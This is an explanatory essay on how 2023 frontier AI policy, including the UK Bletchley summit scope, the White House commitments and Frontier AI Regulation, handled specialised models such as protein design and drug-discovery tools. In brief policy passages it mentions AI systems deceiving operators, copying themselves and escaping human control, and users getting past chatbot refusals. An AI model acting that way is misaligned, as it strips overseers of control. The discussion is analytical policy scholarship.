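# Narrow AI with dangerous capabilities in the frontier AI policy of 2023

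## Frontier AI, narrow AI and the specialised models that caused concern

"Frontier AI" is a term that governments and AI companies took up in 2023 for the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The UK government built the agenda of the first AI Safety Summit around frontier AI and hosted the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. British officials worried mainly about these general models, but also about a smaller group of systems called narrow AI with dangerous capabilities. These are specialised systems that do only one kind of thing but could still contribute to severe harm. The officials' usual example was an AI model for bioengineering.

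After that, some policy documents of 2023 and 2024 covered narrow AI and others left it out. Most later international texts and laws concentrate on general-purpose models. Following the argument requires some terms that are less clearly defined than the official glossaries suggest.

### General-purpose, narrow and foundation models

A general-purpose model can perform a wide variety of tasks. For example, a large language model (a model trained mainly on text) can translate a letter, write code and summarise a contract. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires that such a model "displays significant generality" (quoted in Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025, *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*). Frontier AI, in the UK's 2023 usage, means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Because that standard rises as new models appear, a frontier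 model of 2023 drops out of the category even if the model itself doesn't change.

*Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper of October 2023, defines narrow AI as a system that performs well on a single task or a narrow set of tasks, such as chess. The paper's list of powerful narrow systems includes the protein model AlphaFold, the image generator DALL·E 3 and AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players.

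The term "foundation model" describes how developers make and reuse a model. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani and colleagues (2021) defined it as any model trained on broad data, generally with self-supervision at scale, that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. In self-supervision, the correct answers come from the data itself, so nobody has to label it by hand. For example, a developer can hide words in a text and train the model to restore them. During training the model builds an internal representation of its material. Other developers can then fine-tune the model (train it a little further on a smaller dataset) for tasks its makers did not foresee.

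The contrast between "foundation" and "narrow" AI works well enough for GPT-4 and a chess engine, but not in biology. People often treat the two terms as opposites, as the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, did in its recommendations for the Bletchley summit.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. Developers can therefore train a model on proteins much as they would on text, by hiding letters and having the model fill them in. Meta's ESM-1b learned this way from 250 million protein sequences. Its successor, ESM-2, grew to 15 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The survey *Protein Large Language Models* (2025) describes ESM-2 as "general-purpose", which can only mean general within proteins. xTrimoPGLM, a Chinese model that both analyses and generates proteins, has 100 billion parameters, against 175 billion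 for GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. On one test of antibody structures it scored 0.961, where 1 is a perfect match, just ahead of AlphaFold2's 0.951. *Progress and Opportunities of Foundation Models in Bioinformatics* (2024) classes xTrimoPGLM as a foundation model. Its training fits that label, but it is also narrow, because it works only with proteins and cannot write ordinary prose.

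Whether a protein model is narrow or general depends on what counts as one task, which nobody has settled. Predicting a protein's shape, predicting its function and generating a new protein could be considered quite different tasks, which would make a model that does all three general. Wang and colleagues find no clear consensus even on the terms. They associate task-specific systems with labelled examples and general-purpose ones with self-supervision, but acknowledge in a footnote that some self-supervised systems serve specific tasks. The protein models belong to this last group.

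*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) considers two tests for telling foundation models from narrow ones. The first is how broad the training data are, with a large crawl of the internet counting as broad and weather data as narrow. The second is how many downstream uses the model has, since a language model has more than a model that only makes music. The paper says both tests might be too vague for a legal definition and finds none of the alternatives fully satisfactory.

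Governments have also drawn the line in different places. In 2023, British officials classed an image generator as narrow. The European Commission (2025) included an image generator among the eight models it used to choose a numerical threshold for its guidelines on which models count as general-purpose.

### Training compute

That threshold is an amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. It is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. The model thresholds in the EU AI Act and the US executive order of October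 2023 are set in total operations.

A developer can estimate the figure from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reached. For many models there is a shortcut that needs no knowledge of the hardware:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Developers split the data into tokens, which are small pieces such as word fragments in a text or amino acids in a protein. A token used five times during training counts five times, which matters when developers train repeatedly on a limited dataset.

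The 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020). For each token, the model first runs forwards to make a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 operations. The training software then runs backwards through the model to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4 per parameter. The total is 6 operations per parameter per token, so doubling either the parameters or the tokens doubles the compute.

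The formula suits "dense" transformers, the standard design for language models, in which every parameter is used on every token. It leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the input, a simplification Kaplan and colleagues accept only where the model's internal width is much greater than a twelfth of the input length. None of this is specific to text, so the formula also works for a protein model built the same way. A rough method is often accurate enough, because the Commission asks for estimates within 30 per cent.

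Definitions of total training compute differ. The EU AI Act counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data along with the main training run. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent and downstream developers may repeat it many times.

Regulators like training compute as a measure because a company can calculate it before training starts. Its value as a warning sign depends on scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve predictably as compute grows. Heim and Koessler make this case for general-purpose models. It is much less clear that compute indicates how dangerous a specialised system is, and the best-known demonstration of such danger came from a drug-discovery company that was not competing on scale.

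### A drug-discovery model turned towards toxicity

In 2021 the organisers of a biennial arms control conference in Switzerland invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to look for medicines, to speak about how drug-discovery software could be misused. "The thought had never previously struck us", the company's scientists later wrote, in a line that King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) quotes. Such invitations often prompt speakers to reflect on misuse of their own work, according to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, a 2022 paper on the conference.

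To prepare the talk, Fabio Urbina and colleagues took a program that proposes new molecules and scores them. The score normally penalises predicted toxicity, but they changed it to reward toxicity instead. In under six hours, the program produced about 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic. They included the nerve agent VX and unfamiliar structures that the program predicted would be even more toxic. The team published the result in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022.

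The software only predicted that the 40,000 molecules would be toxic. Nobody made or tested any of them as part of the exercise, so it is wrong to call them 40,000 new chemical weapons, as retellings often do. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, confines the finding to how easily the team redirected the program and how productive the search then was, and leaves the toxicity of the individual structures open. The appearance of VX among the results is some reason to think that the scores tracked something real, but turning a listed candidate into a weapon would take much more work. Urbina and colleagues worried about that work because many companies offer chemical synthesis with few checks on what they make.

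A program that designs drugs to avoid toxicity needs a model of what makes a molecule poisonous, and the same model can be used to design poisons. Removing the dangerous part would therefore remove something drug developers need.

### Protein tools

The other worry in 2023 was about software for working with proteins. AlphaFold2, from the AI company DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. RFdiffusion, from the University of Washington, works in the opposite direction, generating new protein structures to meet a researcher's requirement, such as attaching to a particular target. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, points out that such tools already help with vaccine development and cancer therapy.

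The UK discussion paper names both programs in its passage on biological risk and calls them design tools. This is imprecise, because AlphaFold2 predicts protein structures and does not design proteins. Even an entirely new protein can be harmless. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) treats prediction and design as separate stages in a progression that continues through whole genomes to living organisms, and reaches organisms with hazardous properties only at the last stage.

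In 2023 the design tools were fairly limited, though later models could do more. According to the UK paper, they could design new proteins with single, simple functions and give some support for engineering biological agents. The paper also noted that developers often release these tools openly, which makes safeguards hard to apply. The concern was therefore largely about what later tools might be able to do, and about the difficulty of recalling a tool once anyone could download it.

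### Barriers and ceilings

Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at the University of Oxford, connected the specialised tools to the chatbots in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, first posted in June 2023. The paper distinguishes large language models from what Sandbrink (2023) named biological design tools, which are systems trained on biological data that can help design proteins or other biological agents. The glossary of the UK discussion paper, published four months later, defines these tools in nearly the same words.

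Language models, on his account, may lower the barriers to misuse. They can pull scattered knowledge together, explain it to a non-expert and help when an experiment goes wrong, and in time they may direct laboratory robots. Design tools may raise the ceiling of harm. A skilled group might use them to create an agent worse than anything in nature, and a state might find biological weapons more attractive if their effects became more predictable. They could also weaken existing controls, because companies that sell synthetic DNA screen orders largely by comparing them with known pathogens and toxins. Sandbrink set out the possible effects in a grid, which assumes that nobody adds safeguards:

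| | Without language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Without design tools | Only a small number of actors can cause large-scale harm | More people can reach existing capabilities |
| With design tools | The ceiling of capabilities rises | The ceiling rises, and more people can reach it |

Sandbrink argued that language models and biological design tools together could make the most harmful biological agents both worse and more widely accessible. A language model might let someone operate a design tool in plain English, or help them turn a finished design into a physical agent. He also thought that language models fine-tuned on biological data could become the most powerful design tools, in which case his distinction between the two would no longer hold.

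Little of this was established in 2023, and Sandbrink called the risks "still largely speculative". For the claim about barriers, he cited a one-hour exercise in which students without scientific training used chatbots to gather information relevant to pandemics. The exercise had no comparison group searching the internet, so it could not show what the chatbots added. He also doubted that an AI assistant could pass on every practical skill, such as the muscle memory of handling a pipette. Controlled studies since then have given mixed results, and Chan and colleagues conclude that AI helps more with digital tasks than with physical ones. The claim about ceilings was harder to test because it concerned tools that did not exist yet.

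A policymaker worried about barriers would look to the big general models that millions of people use, while one worried about ceilings would look to specialised software used by a small number of experts, much of it from universities. The UK discussion paper gave policymakers a reason to watch both when it warned that frontier AI can instruct specialised systems and make them more accessible.

### July 2023 to February 2024

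The main documents followed within eight months.

- July 2023: Anderljung and colleagues publish *Frontier AI Regulation*, a proposal for rules on highly capable foundation models.
- 26 September 2023: the UK government publishes the scope of its summit, which takes in some narrow AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reports calls to look beyond frontier AI.
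- 26 October 2023: the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, gives a speech on the summit, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023) records. The discussion paper on frontier AI comes out in the same month.
- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110 in the United States. On the same day the G7 countries issue a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.
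- 1 and 2 November 2023: governments meet at Bletchley Park and issue the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. On the second, a statement published by the UK government sets out plans for a "State of the Science" report whose scope is frontier AI models.
- December 2023: EU negotiators reach political agreement on the AI Act.
- 6 February 2024: the UK government responds to the consultation on its AI regulation white paper, and gives highly capable narrow AI a category of its own.

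## The July 2023 proposals limited to foundation models

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper published in July 2023, was the source of much of the Bletchley summit's focus four months later, according to *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI* (2023), an article by the British law firm Bristows. Later that July, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and four of them founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The paper, the commitments and the Forum all concentrate on general models, and developers of those models took part in all three.

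### Who wrote the paper and what it covers

Eight of the paper's 24 authors listed an AI developer among their affiliations: four OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere For AI. The others came mostly from universities and research institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. According to a note on the first page, not all the authors endorse every claim, and their employers don't necessarily endorse any.

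*Frontier AI Regulation* defines frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. Its examples include helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and deceiving people to escape their control. The definition covers models that only might have such abilities because many of the proposed rules would apply before anyone knew what a model could do. The authors thought that no model in use in mid-2023 had reached this level, but that regulators should assume the next generation might.

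Some of them would have left danger out of the definition and covered any development that pushes at the frontier of broad capabilities. If the definition includes danger, a regulator has to judge how dangerous a model might be before knowing whether the rules apply to it.

### Three problems and the rules proposed for them

The authors gave three reasons why ordinary regulation, which mostly deals with how people use AI in particular sectors, would not be enough.

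The first problem described in "Frontier AI Regulation" is the "unexpected capabilities problem". A language model's overall performance improves smoothly with more training compute, but a particular ability, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, can improve suddenly. Nobody can test a model for everything it might be able to do. Users also find new abilities after release, for example by connecting the model to other software or asking it to reason step by step. Some researchers consider the sudden jumps a "mirage" produced by all-or-nothing scoring. According to the paper, however, all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, since an answer to a maths problem is either right or wrong.

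The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model they have released. They can train it to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. The same output can also be harmless or harmful depending on who uses it, and the developer often cannot tell which it will be.

The proliferation problem is that models spread beyond their developers. The most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but much less to run, so far more people could misuse one than could build one. Some developers publish their models' weights (the trained parameters), which lets anyone with suitable hardware run and modify the models. Thieves may steal weights that developers keep private. Competitors also commonly reproduce a new result within one or two years. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights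 of its language model LLaMa, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

"Frontier AI Regulation" therefore called for oversight to start during development. It proposed official processes for setting safety standards, along with registration and reporting duties so that regulators would know what companies were building. For enforcement, it discussed voluntary certification, a regulator with the power to impose fines, and licences to release a frontier model or even to develop one. It compared the development licence to the US programme that registers people who hold dangerous pathogens and toxins. It argued that licensing would be excessive for the models of 2023 and justified only by evidence of possible large-scale harm.

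Under the suggested standards, developers would test each model for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably it can be controlled, let outside experts examine it, and use the results to decide whether and how to release it. They would then repeat a lighter version of the tests, perhaps every three months. The paper illustrates the release decision with four hypothetical systems of increasing risk. The systems differ in how much they can do in biology, but all four are chatbots or general-purpose assistants rather than biological design tools.

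### The reason for leaving narrow models out

The definition in *Frontier AI Regulation* "excludes narrow models, even when these models could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities", such as a model that optimises compounds for toxicity. The law firm Bristows is therefore right that such a model falls outside the definition. But Bristows also writes that the paper treats broad deployment, meaning release through chatbots and other general platforms, as the crucial difference between general and narrow models. The paper mentions broad deployment only as something foundation models often have in common, and gives a different reason for excluding narrow models.

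The paper leaves out narrow models because of what their developers intend. A model that optimises toxicity, or the virulence of a pathogen, could lead to harm that its developer intended or at least foresaw, so more targeted regulation may suit it better. A footnote adds that existing laws should already cover the deliberate creation of dangerous narrow models, though the paper doesn't name any. The footnote also argues that closing any gap in these laws would be "appropriate and urgent", and that the developer's state of mind makes liability easier to establish.

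This reasoning works for someone who sets out to build a poison designer, but much less well for the case the paper cites, a drug-discovery program that Urbina and colleagues turned towards toxicity. Had an outsider reversed the scoring, the bad intent would have been the outsider's, and the program's makers, who had never thought about misuse, would not have foreseen the harm. After Urbina and colleagues published in 2022, other developers of such software could hardly claim not to have foreseen misuse. But a company like OpenAI also knows that others might misuse its useful product, and the paper does not treat liability as enough in that case.

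Another weakness of liability is that it usually comes after the damage. An appendix to the paper justifies special rules for frontier models on the grounds that they could cause harms so serious that remedies after the event would be insufficient. If a specialised model contributed to harm on that scale, suing its developer would be just as inadequate. "Targeted regulation" could include controls in advance, and the paper supports one, the screening of orders by companies that make synthetic DNA, which can work whichever kind of model produced the design. It proposes nothing comparable for the specialised models themselves.

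The exclusion is also somewhat at odds with the paper's own evidence. To show that AI's ability to help design weapons is "starting to emerge", the paper first cites the drug-discovery experiment. Its second example, a language model connected to a remotely controlled laboratory, is much closer to the systems its proposals would regulate.

Under another footnote, a foundation model counts as frontier AI if fine-tuning could make it severely dangerous in some narrow field. A large protein model might therefore qualify if regulators accepted it as a foundation model, but the paper's tests of breadth are too loose to determine whether it is one.

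"Frontier AI Regulation" raised the possibility of exempting all models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, an amount of compute it estimated would cost roughly $100 million or more. This would probably have exempted protein models in practice. By the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D (compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens), a protein model with xTrimoPGLM's 100 billion parameters would need about 170 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. The 250 million sequences used for ESM-1b, even at 400 amino acids each, come to only 100 billion tokens. The paper justified the exemption by a link between compute and the breadth and depth of a foundation model's abilities, which is little evidence about a model trained only on proteins.

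### How far the three problems depend on generality

Unexpected capabilities are mostly a problem of general models. Someone who trains a model to predict toxicity knows which ability to worry about, whereas a chatbot's developer has to check for many, including chemistry, hacking and persuasion. Specialised models can still surprise people, as the drug-discovery team found, but the team was surprised by how someone could use an ability it already knew about. The case for extra testing before release is therefore weaker for narrow models, but some case remains because even a known ability can be hard to test. For example, checking whether a predicted poison is really poisonous could mean making it.

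Deployment safety depends only partly on how general a model is. Users can trick chatbots into answering requests they were trained to refuse, while a program that scores molecules usually has no refusals to get around. But good and bad uses are just as hard to separate in specialised software, as the drug-discovery experiment showed. A specialised tool on a company's own servers might even be easier to protect than a chatbot, because it has fewer users and the company could check who they are. The company can't do this once the weights are public.

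Proliferation hardly depends on how general a model is. Two of the five examples in the paper's table of how models spread are specialised. Nvidia published StyleGAN, which generates realistic human faces, in February 2019, and fake social media accounts were using its pictures later that year. DeepMind announced AlphaFold2 in November 2020, and two years later other researchers released OpenFold, which was similarly capable but needed much less training data and was easier to run. The paper cautions that the examples may not be typical and that some are benign. Still, a specialised model with open weights is as hard to recall as a general one, and easier to copy if it is cheap to train.

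That low cost is a better argument for treating narrow models separately than the one about intent. *Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledges that its scheme relies partly on frontier models staying so expensive that only a few companies can build them. If millions of people could build them, it suggests, governments might do better to regulate how people use the models and to build defences against misuse. University laboratories can already build many specialised models, and licensing every such laboratory would be a much larger task than licensing a handful of companies.

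### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The commitments included internal and external testing of their models for dangerous behaviour, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased weights and helping people recognise AI-generated audio and images. The testing was to cover biological, chemical and radiological risks, including how AI could "lower barriers to entry" for weapons. Sandbrink had linked that danger mainly to language models.

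Where the commitments refer to specific models, they cover only new generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A new model had to be more powerful than those listed in the text, which were GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for image generation, DALL·E 2, so these commitments did not cover any of the five. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, describe the target as general-purpose models, but the commitments do not use that phrase.

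DALL·E 2 is the one specialised model on the list, at least by the standard of British officials, who classed its successor as narrow three months later. Because it is listed, an image generator only had to outdo other image generators to be covered, not match GPT-4 at everything else. The text sets no similar standard for chemistry or biology, though the companies could have agreed one. A program that generates proteins is a generative model, but it would be hard to call it "overall more powerful" than GPT-4.

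Within three days, Tim Fist, one of the paper's authors, wrote that the commitments seemed to leave out narrower systems and that regulating these would also be important. His comments appeared in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a commentary by researchers at the Center for a New American Security. He thought voluntary pledges for narrow systems would be "near impossible" to secure, because far more organisations can build them than can build frontier ones. That explains why the White House might start with seven large companies, but it also suggests that specialised models would need binding rules. His colleague Caleb Withers welcomed the promise of outside testing and illustrated the danger with AlphaFold2 and the drug-discovery experiment, neither of which the commitments would have covered.

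Eight more companies joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Their text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), names no models and compares each new model with the signatory's own most powerful one. The commitments could therefore cover a specialised generative model from a company that makes nothing more powerful. However, the introduction describes the subject as "generative AI (foundation) model technology", and none of the eight companies specialised in drug discovery or protein design.

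### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum five days after the July commitments, in a joint statement that Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*. The Forum was to develop safety tests, identify good practice and share information with governments. Its founders defined frontier models as large-scale models that go beyond the most advanced existing ones and "can perform a wide variety of tasks". This definition requires generality more plainly than the other two July texts do, and it has no exception for images. The UK used a similar definition in September but added some narrow AI to its summit's scope.

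| Text | Developers of general models involved | Test for inclusion | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Regulation* | Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Cohere For AI among the authors | Highly capable foundation model that could be severely dangerous | Excluded, even if dangerous |
| White House commitments, July | All seven signatories | Generative and overall beyond the industry frontier | Image generators only |
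| Google's joint statement on the Forum | All four founders | Beyond the most advanced models and able to do many tasks | Excluded |

Taken literally, the Forum's definition excluded a model once it became one of the "existing" models. The current version, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, is looser and covers a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least a year. Performance can be measured by ordinary benchmarks or by tests of high-risk capabilities, so dangerous capabilities can now count, but only in general-purpose models.

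*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which shares some authors with the paper, moved in the same direction. It uses a slight variation of the UK's definition of frontier AI and no longer makes dangerous capabilities part of the definition. It also warns that a regulation is too narrow if it misses systems that pose significant risks, and that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk.

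OpenAI, Google and Microsoft contributed staff or signatures to all three July texts. The rules and promises fell mainly on their own most important products, so it would be too simple to conclude that they wrote the scope to suit themselves. Google had something to gain from the exclusion, because its subsidiary DeepMind had made AlphaFold2, but nothing in the texts shows that this influenced anyone. The exclusion had a more obvious effect on who took part. No company specializing in drug discovery or protein design signed the White House commitments or helped found the Forum. A company that made only tools for those fields could not have joined the Forum later either, because members have to develop and deploy frontier models.

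## The UK summit's scope document of September 2023

On 4 September 2023 the UK government announced that the summit would deal with risks from "the most powerful AI systems", such as easier access to information that could undermine biosecurity. These first plans did not mention narrow AI, and the biosecurity example suggests a chatbot more than a protein design tool. Three weeks later, officials published a fuller guide that added a few specialised systems to the agenda.

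The UK government's guide *AI Safety Summit* (2023) is a short introduction to the event. Its publication page gives the date as 25 September, although Infosecurity Magazine reported it as the 26th. The guide's definition of frontier AI resembles the one the Frontier Model Forum adopted in July, but it includes models that match the most advanced ones as well as those that exceed them, so GPT-4 counted as frontier AI in 2023.

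Officials wrote that the most dangerous capabilities could lie at the frontier of general-purpose AI and, "in some cases", in "specific narrow AI". Infosecurity Magazine quoted a similar phrase, "very specific narrow systems", when it covered the guide's publication, so narrow AI was not a late addition. Including it departed from *Frontier AI Regulation*, which excluded narrow models even when they were dangerous.

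### The diagram

A diagram in the guide sorts AI systems into four groups. The UK government's discussion paper reprinted it in October with a text description, which lists the groups and whether each is in scope but gives no axis labels. The names of the groups imply two dimensions, how general a system is and how much harm it could do:

| | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| Higher potential for harm | **In scope:** narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering | **In scope:** frontier AI, such as cutting-edge large language models |
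| Lower potential for harm | **Out of scope:** low-risk narrow systems | **Out of scope:** foundation models below the frontier |

The summit's scope therefore included dangerous narrow AI, even though it did not count as "frontier AI". Some writers have since broadened the term. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) applies it to models at the frontier in "general-purpose or specialized domains", though it adds that such systems are typically built around a foundation model with broad abilities.

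The four groups don't quite fit the two dimensions, because officials used a different test for each kind of system. A narrow system had to have a dangerous capability, while a general model only had to be as capable as the best. The groups therefore leave out a general model that is weaker than the best but still dangerous, such as one fine-tuned for hacking. Such models came up at the summit. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote that delegates' doubts about openly available models seemed to be almost entirely about Meta's Llama 2, which was less capable than GPT-4.

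Protein models are hard to place for another reason. Meta's ESM-2 is a foundation model well below the frontier, which would put it out of scope, but it is also useful for bioengineering, which could put it in scope if someone judged it dangerous. It makes sense to give the bioengineering example priority, since the diagram would otherwise exclude many of the models that the example seems to describe.

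Officials also did not explain how to tell whether a narrow system is dangerous. They gave one example, but no list of capabilities and no compute threshold. This would be a serious fault in a law, but it matters less in a guide that only set the agenda for a two-day meeting of about 100 people.

### Why officials included narrow AI

In the guide, the UK government reasoned that nobody could be certain how narrow or general the riskiest future systems would be, and that narrow AI might create risks as a tool for general AI.

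The uncertainty about future systems is a good reason to keep a subject on an agenda, because discussing it takes little effort and ignoring it could lead to serious harm. But it doesn't imply that any narrow system of 2023 was dangerous, or help in choosing which ones to watch. Officials must have had some other reason for picking bioengineering. One likely influence is Jonas Sandbrink's June paper on biological design tools, since the discussion paper borrowed Sandbrink's definition of these tools almost word for word.

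*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July, argues that targeted laws suit narrow models better because their developers usually intend or foresee the harm. Uncertainty does not answer that argument. The paper's position is still compatible with the summit guide's, because the paper was about which models should face registration and perhaps licensing, and the guide was about what governments should discuss.

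A language model can plan a task, pass part of it to a specialised program and work with the result. The UK government's discussion paper describes AI agents (language models with software that lets them take a series of actions) that search the web and write code to run laboratory robots to help make chemicals. It also predicts that narrow and general models will work together, and cites HuggingGPT, a 2023 system in which ChatGPT assigns tasks to specialised models. Someone who tests a language model without such tools may underestimate what a user could do with the combination.

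This argument helps identify which narrow systems matter, namely those that would add most to what a general model can already do. But it could lead a government to test general models with the tools attached and never examine the tools separately. Such tests would miss the skilled scientist who runs a design tool without a chatbot, which is the case Sandbrink had in mind when he warned that these tools could raise the ceiling of harm. The guide mentions neither this case nor the possibility that a language model below the frontier might be good enough to operate a dangerous tool.

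The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) record that future frontier models will be able to connect to other systems, in so many possible combinations that the results are hard to anticipate before release. The summaries conclude that developers must test new frontier models rigorously and in secure conditions.

### Two meanings of "narrow"

Officials used "narrow" confusingly in the sentence that introduces the two reasons. They wrote that the summit should also consider the risks of "this technology in use cases", and added, "We refer to this sometimes as narrow AI systems." Since the sentence begins with frontier AI, "this technology" seems to mean general models put to particular uses. A customer-service assistant built on GPT-4 would then be narrow AI. The glossary's statement that frontier AI can "enable narrow use cases" supports this reading,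 but its separate entry for narrow AI describes a system designed for a specific task.

If narrow AI means a particular use of a general model, a government can address much of the risk by testing that model. A separate protein model would need separate attention, because testing GPT-4 would not show what the protein model can do.

The guide makes more sense if "narrow" means specialised systems. Officials wondered how narrow or general the riskiest systems would be, and they would have had little reason to ask this if the narrow ones were only general models in use. The diagram's example is also a model for bioengineering, not a use of a chatbot. But the other meaning was common in Whitehall. A week after the summit, Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's two summit representatives, told MPs that the government's white paper on AI regulation took "a sector-led approach to narrow AI",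 according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). The white paper relied on existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields, whatever the kind of model.

A PDF of the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* differs slightly from the web version, which officials updated on 31 October. The PDF is probably the older text, but this copy is not the first upload, because it already includes a change officials made after publication to the date of an online question session.

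| Passage | PDF | Web version of 31 October |
|---|---|---|
| Where narrow AI comes in | Risks in "certain use cases" | Risks in "use cases" |
| What a narrow system learns | Does not automatically transfer "to a wide variety of tasks" | Does not automatically transfer |
| What AI is | "Products and services" | "Software" |

Without "certain", the sentence about use cases could refer to any use of AI. The shorter glossary entry makes the definition of narrow AI stricter. ESM-2 can apply what it learned about proteins to several protein tasks, so it might not count as narrow under the web wording but still could under the PDF wording. The change from products to software has the opposite effect for university research, since a protein model a laboratory gives away is clearly software but may not be a product or a service.

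These edits are weak evidence of a change in policy. The UK government's change log records the new date for the question session, a summary of events held before the summit and a list of attendees, but no change to the wording on scope. The PDF and the web page may have differed from the start. Both give the same two reasons for including narrow AI and the same two categories of risk.

### Misuse and loss of control

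Those categories were misuse and loss of control. Misuse was the use of new AI capabilities to help with biological attacks, cyberattacks, the development of dangerous technologies or interference with critical systems. Loss of control covered risks from advanced systems that people would want to keep in line with their values and intentions. Officials expected such harms to arise mostly at the frontier, and from narrow systems only in "a small number of cases".

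A specialised model can pose a misuse risk. The bioengineering example fits the biological part of the description, and the drug-discovery program that Fabio Urbina and colleagues redirected towards toxic molecules would fit "dangerous technologies". A specialised program for finding software flaws could fit the part about cyberattacks, though the guide doesn't give that example.

Loss of control is much harder to connect to a specialised model. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published at the time of the summit, lists the abilities that might lead to it: deceiving human operators, copying itself without human help and adapting to attempts to intervene. A model that predicts protein shapes has none of these. AlphaGo pursues a goal, but only on a Go board. A narrow system that runs a power grid could fail and cause a disaster, which the guide's broad definition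 of safety would cover because it includes accidents. But this would be an ordinary failure, because the system would not be resisting human control.

Narrow AI therefore belongs in the loss-of-control category mainly as a tool, because a general system that had escaped human control could do more damage with a protein design program. Of the two categories, only misuse plausibly covers the risk that a specialised model poses by itself.

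### What officials said about the category

No official, including Clifford and his fellow representative Jonathan Black, appears to have publicly explained why the government added narrow AI between 4 and 25 September. The two reasons in the guide are the only explanation available.

Before the summit, Clifford warned in a PoliticsHome article, *Britain can become a leader in AI safety*, that AI could help people design and use biological and cyber weapons. He discussed ChatGPT, the next generation of large models and the companies that build them, but not specialised systems.

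On 8 November Clifford and Emran Mian, a senior official at the science department, answered questions from the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee for a full session, and neither mentioned dangerous narrow AI. Clifford told the MPs that, outside frontier models, AI mostly makes existing problems larger and does not create new kinds. He said regulators might need more staff and skills, but not new powers. He gave the example of medicines, which have to be safe and effective whether a human or a machine designed them. He described general purpose AI as "the one exception".

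That leaves little room for the bioengineering models in the diagram. Medicines regulation was designed to protect patients from bad drugs, not to stop someone from using drug-discovery software to look for poisons. Clifford also praised the white paper for leaving alone companies that do not build extremely capable general models, because they are not doing anything "unusually dangerous". He was answering a question about small businesses that build products on top of large models, so he may not have been thinking of biology. Even so, a week after the summit ended, the government's best-known spokesman on it treated danger and generality as the same thing.

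The summit's practical arrangements followed the same pattern. The discussion paper included the diagram that put narrow AI in scope, but said just below it that the paper would not cover powerful narrow systems such as AlphaFold. On the second day, nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models before release. They were the seven signatories of the White House commitments in July, plus Mistral and xAI, and none specialised in biology. Readers outside government also overlooked narrow AI. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the event would focus "only" on frontier AI, and Frank at CSIS described the scope as foundation models at the research frontier.

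### The dispute over breadth

Most critics of the scope thought it too limited. They wanted the summit to address the harm AI already does in everyday life, rather than to cover more biological models.

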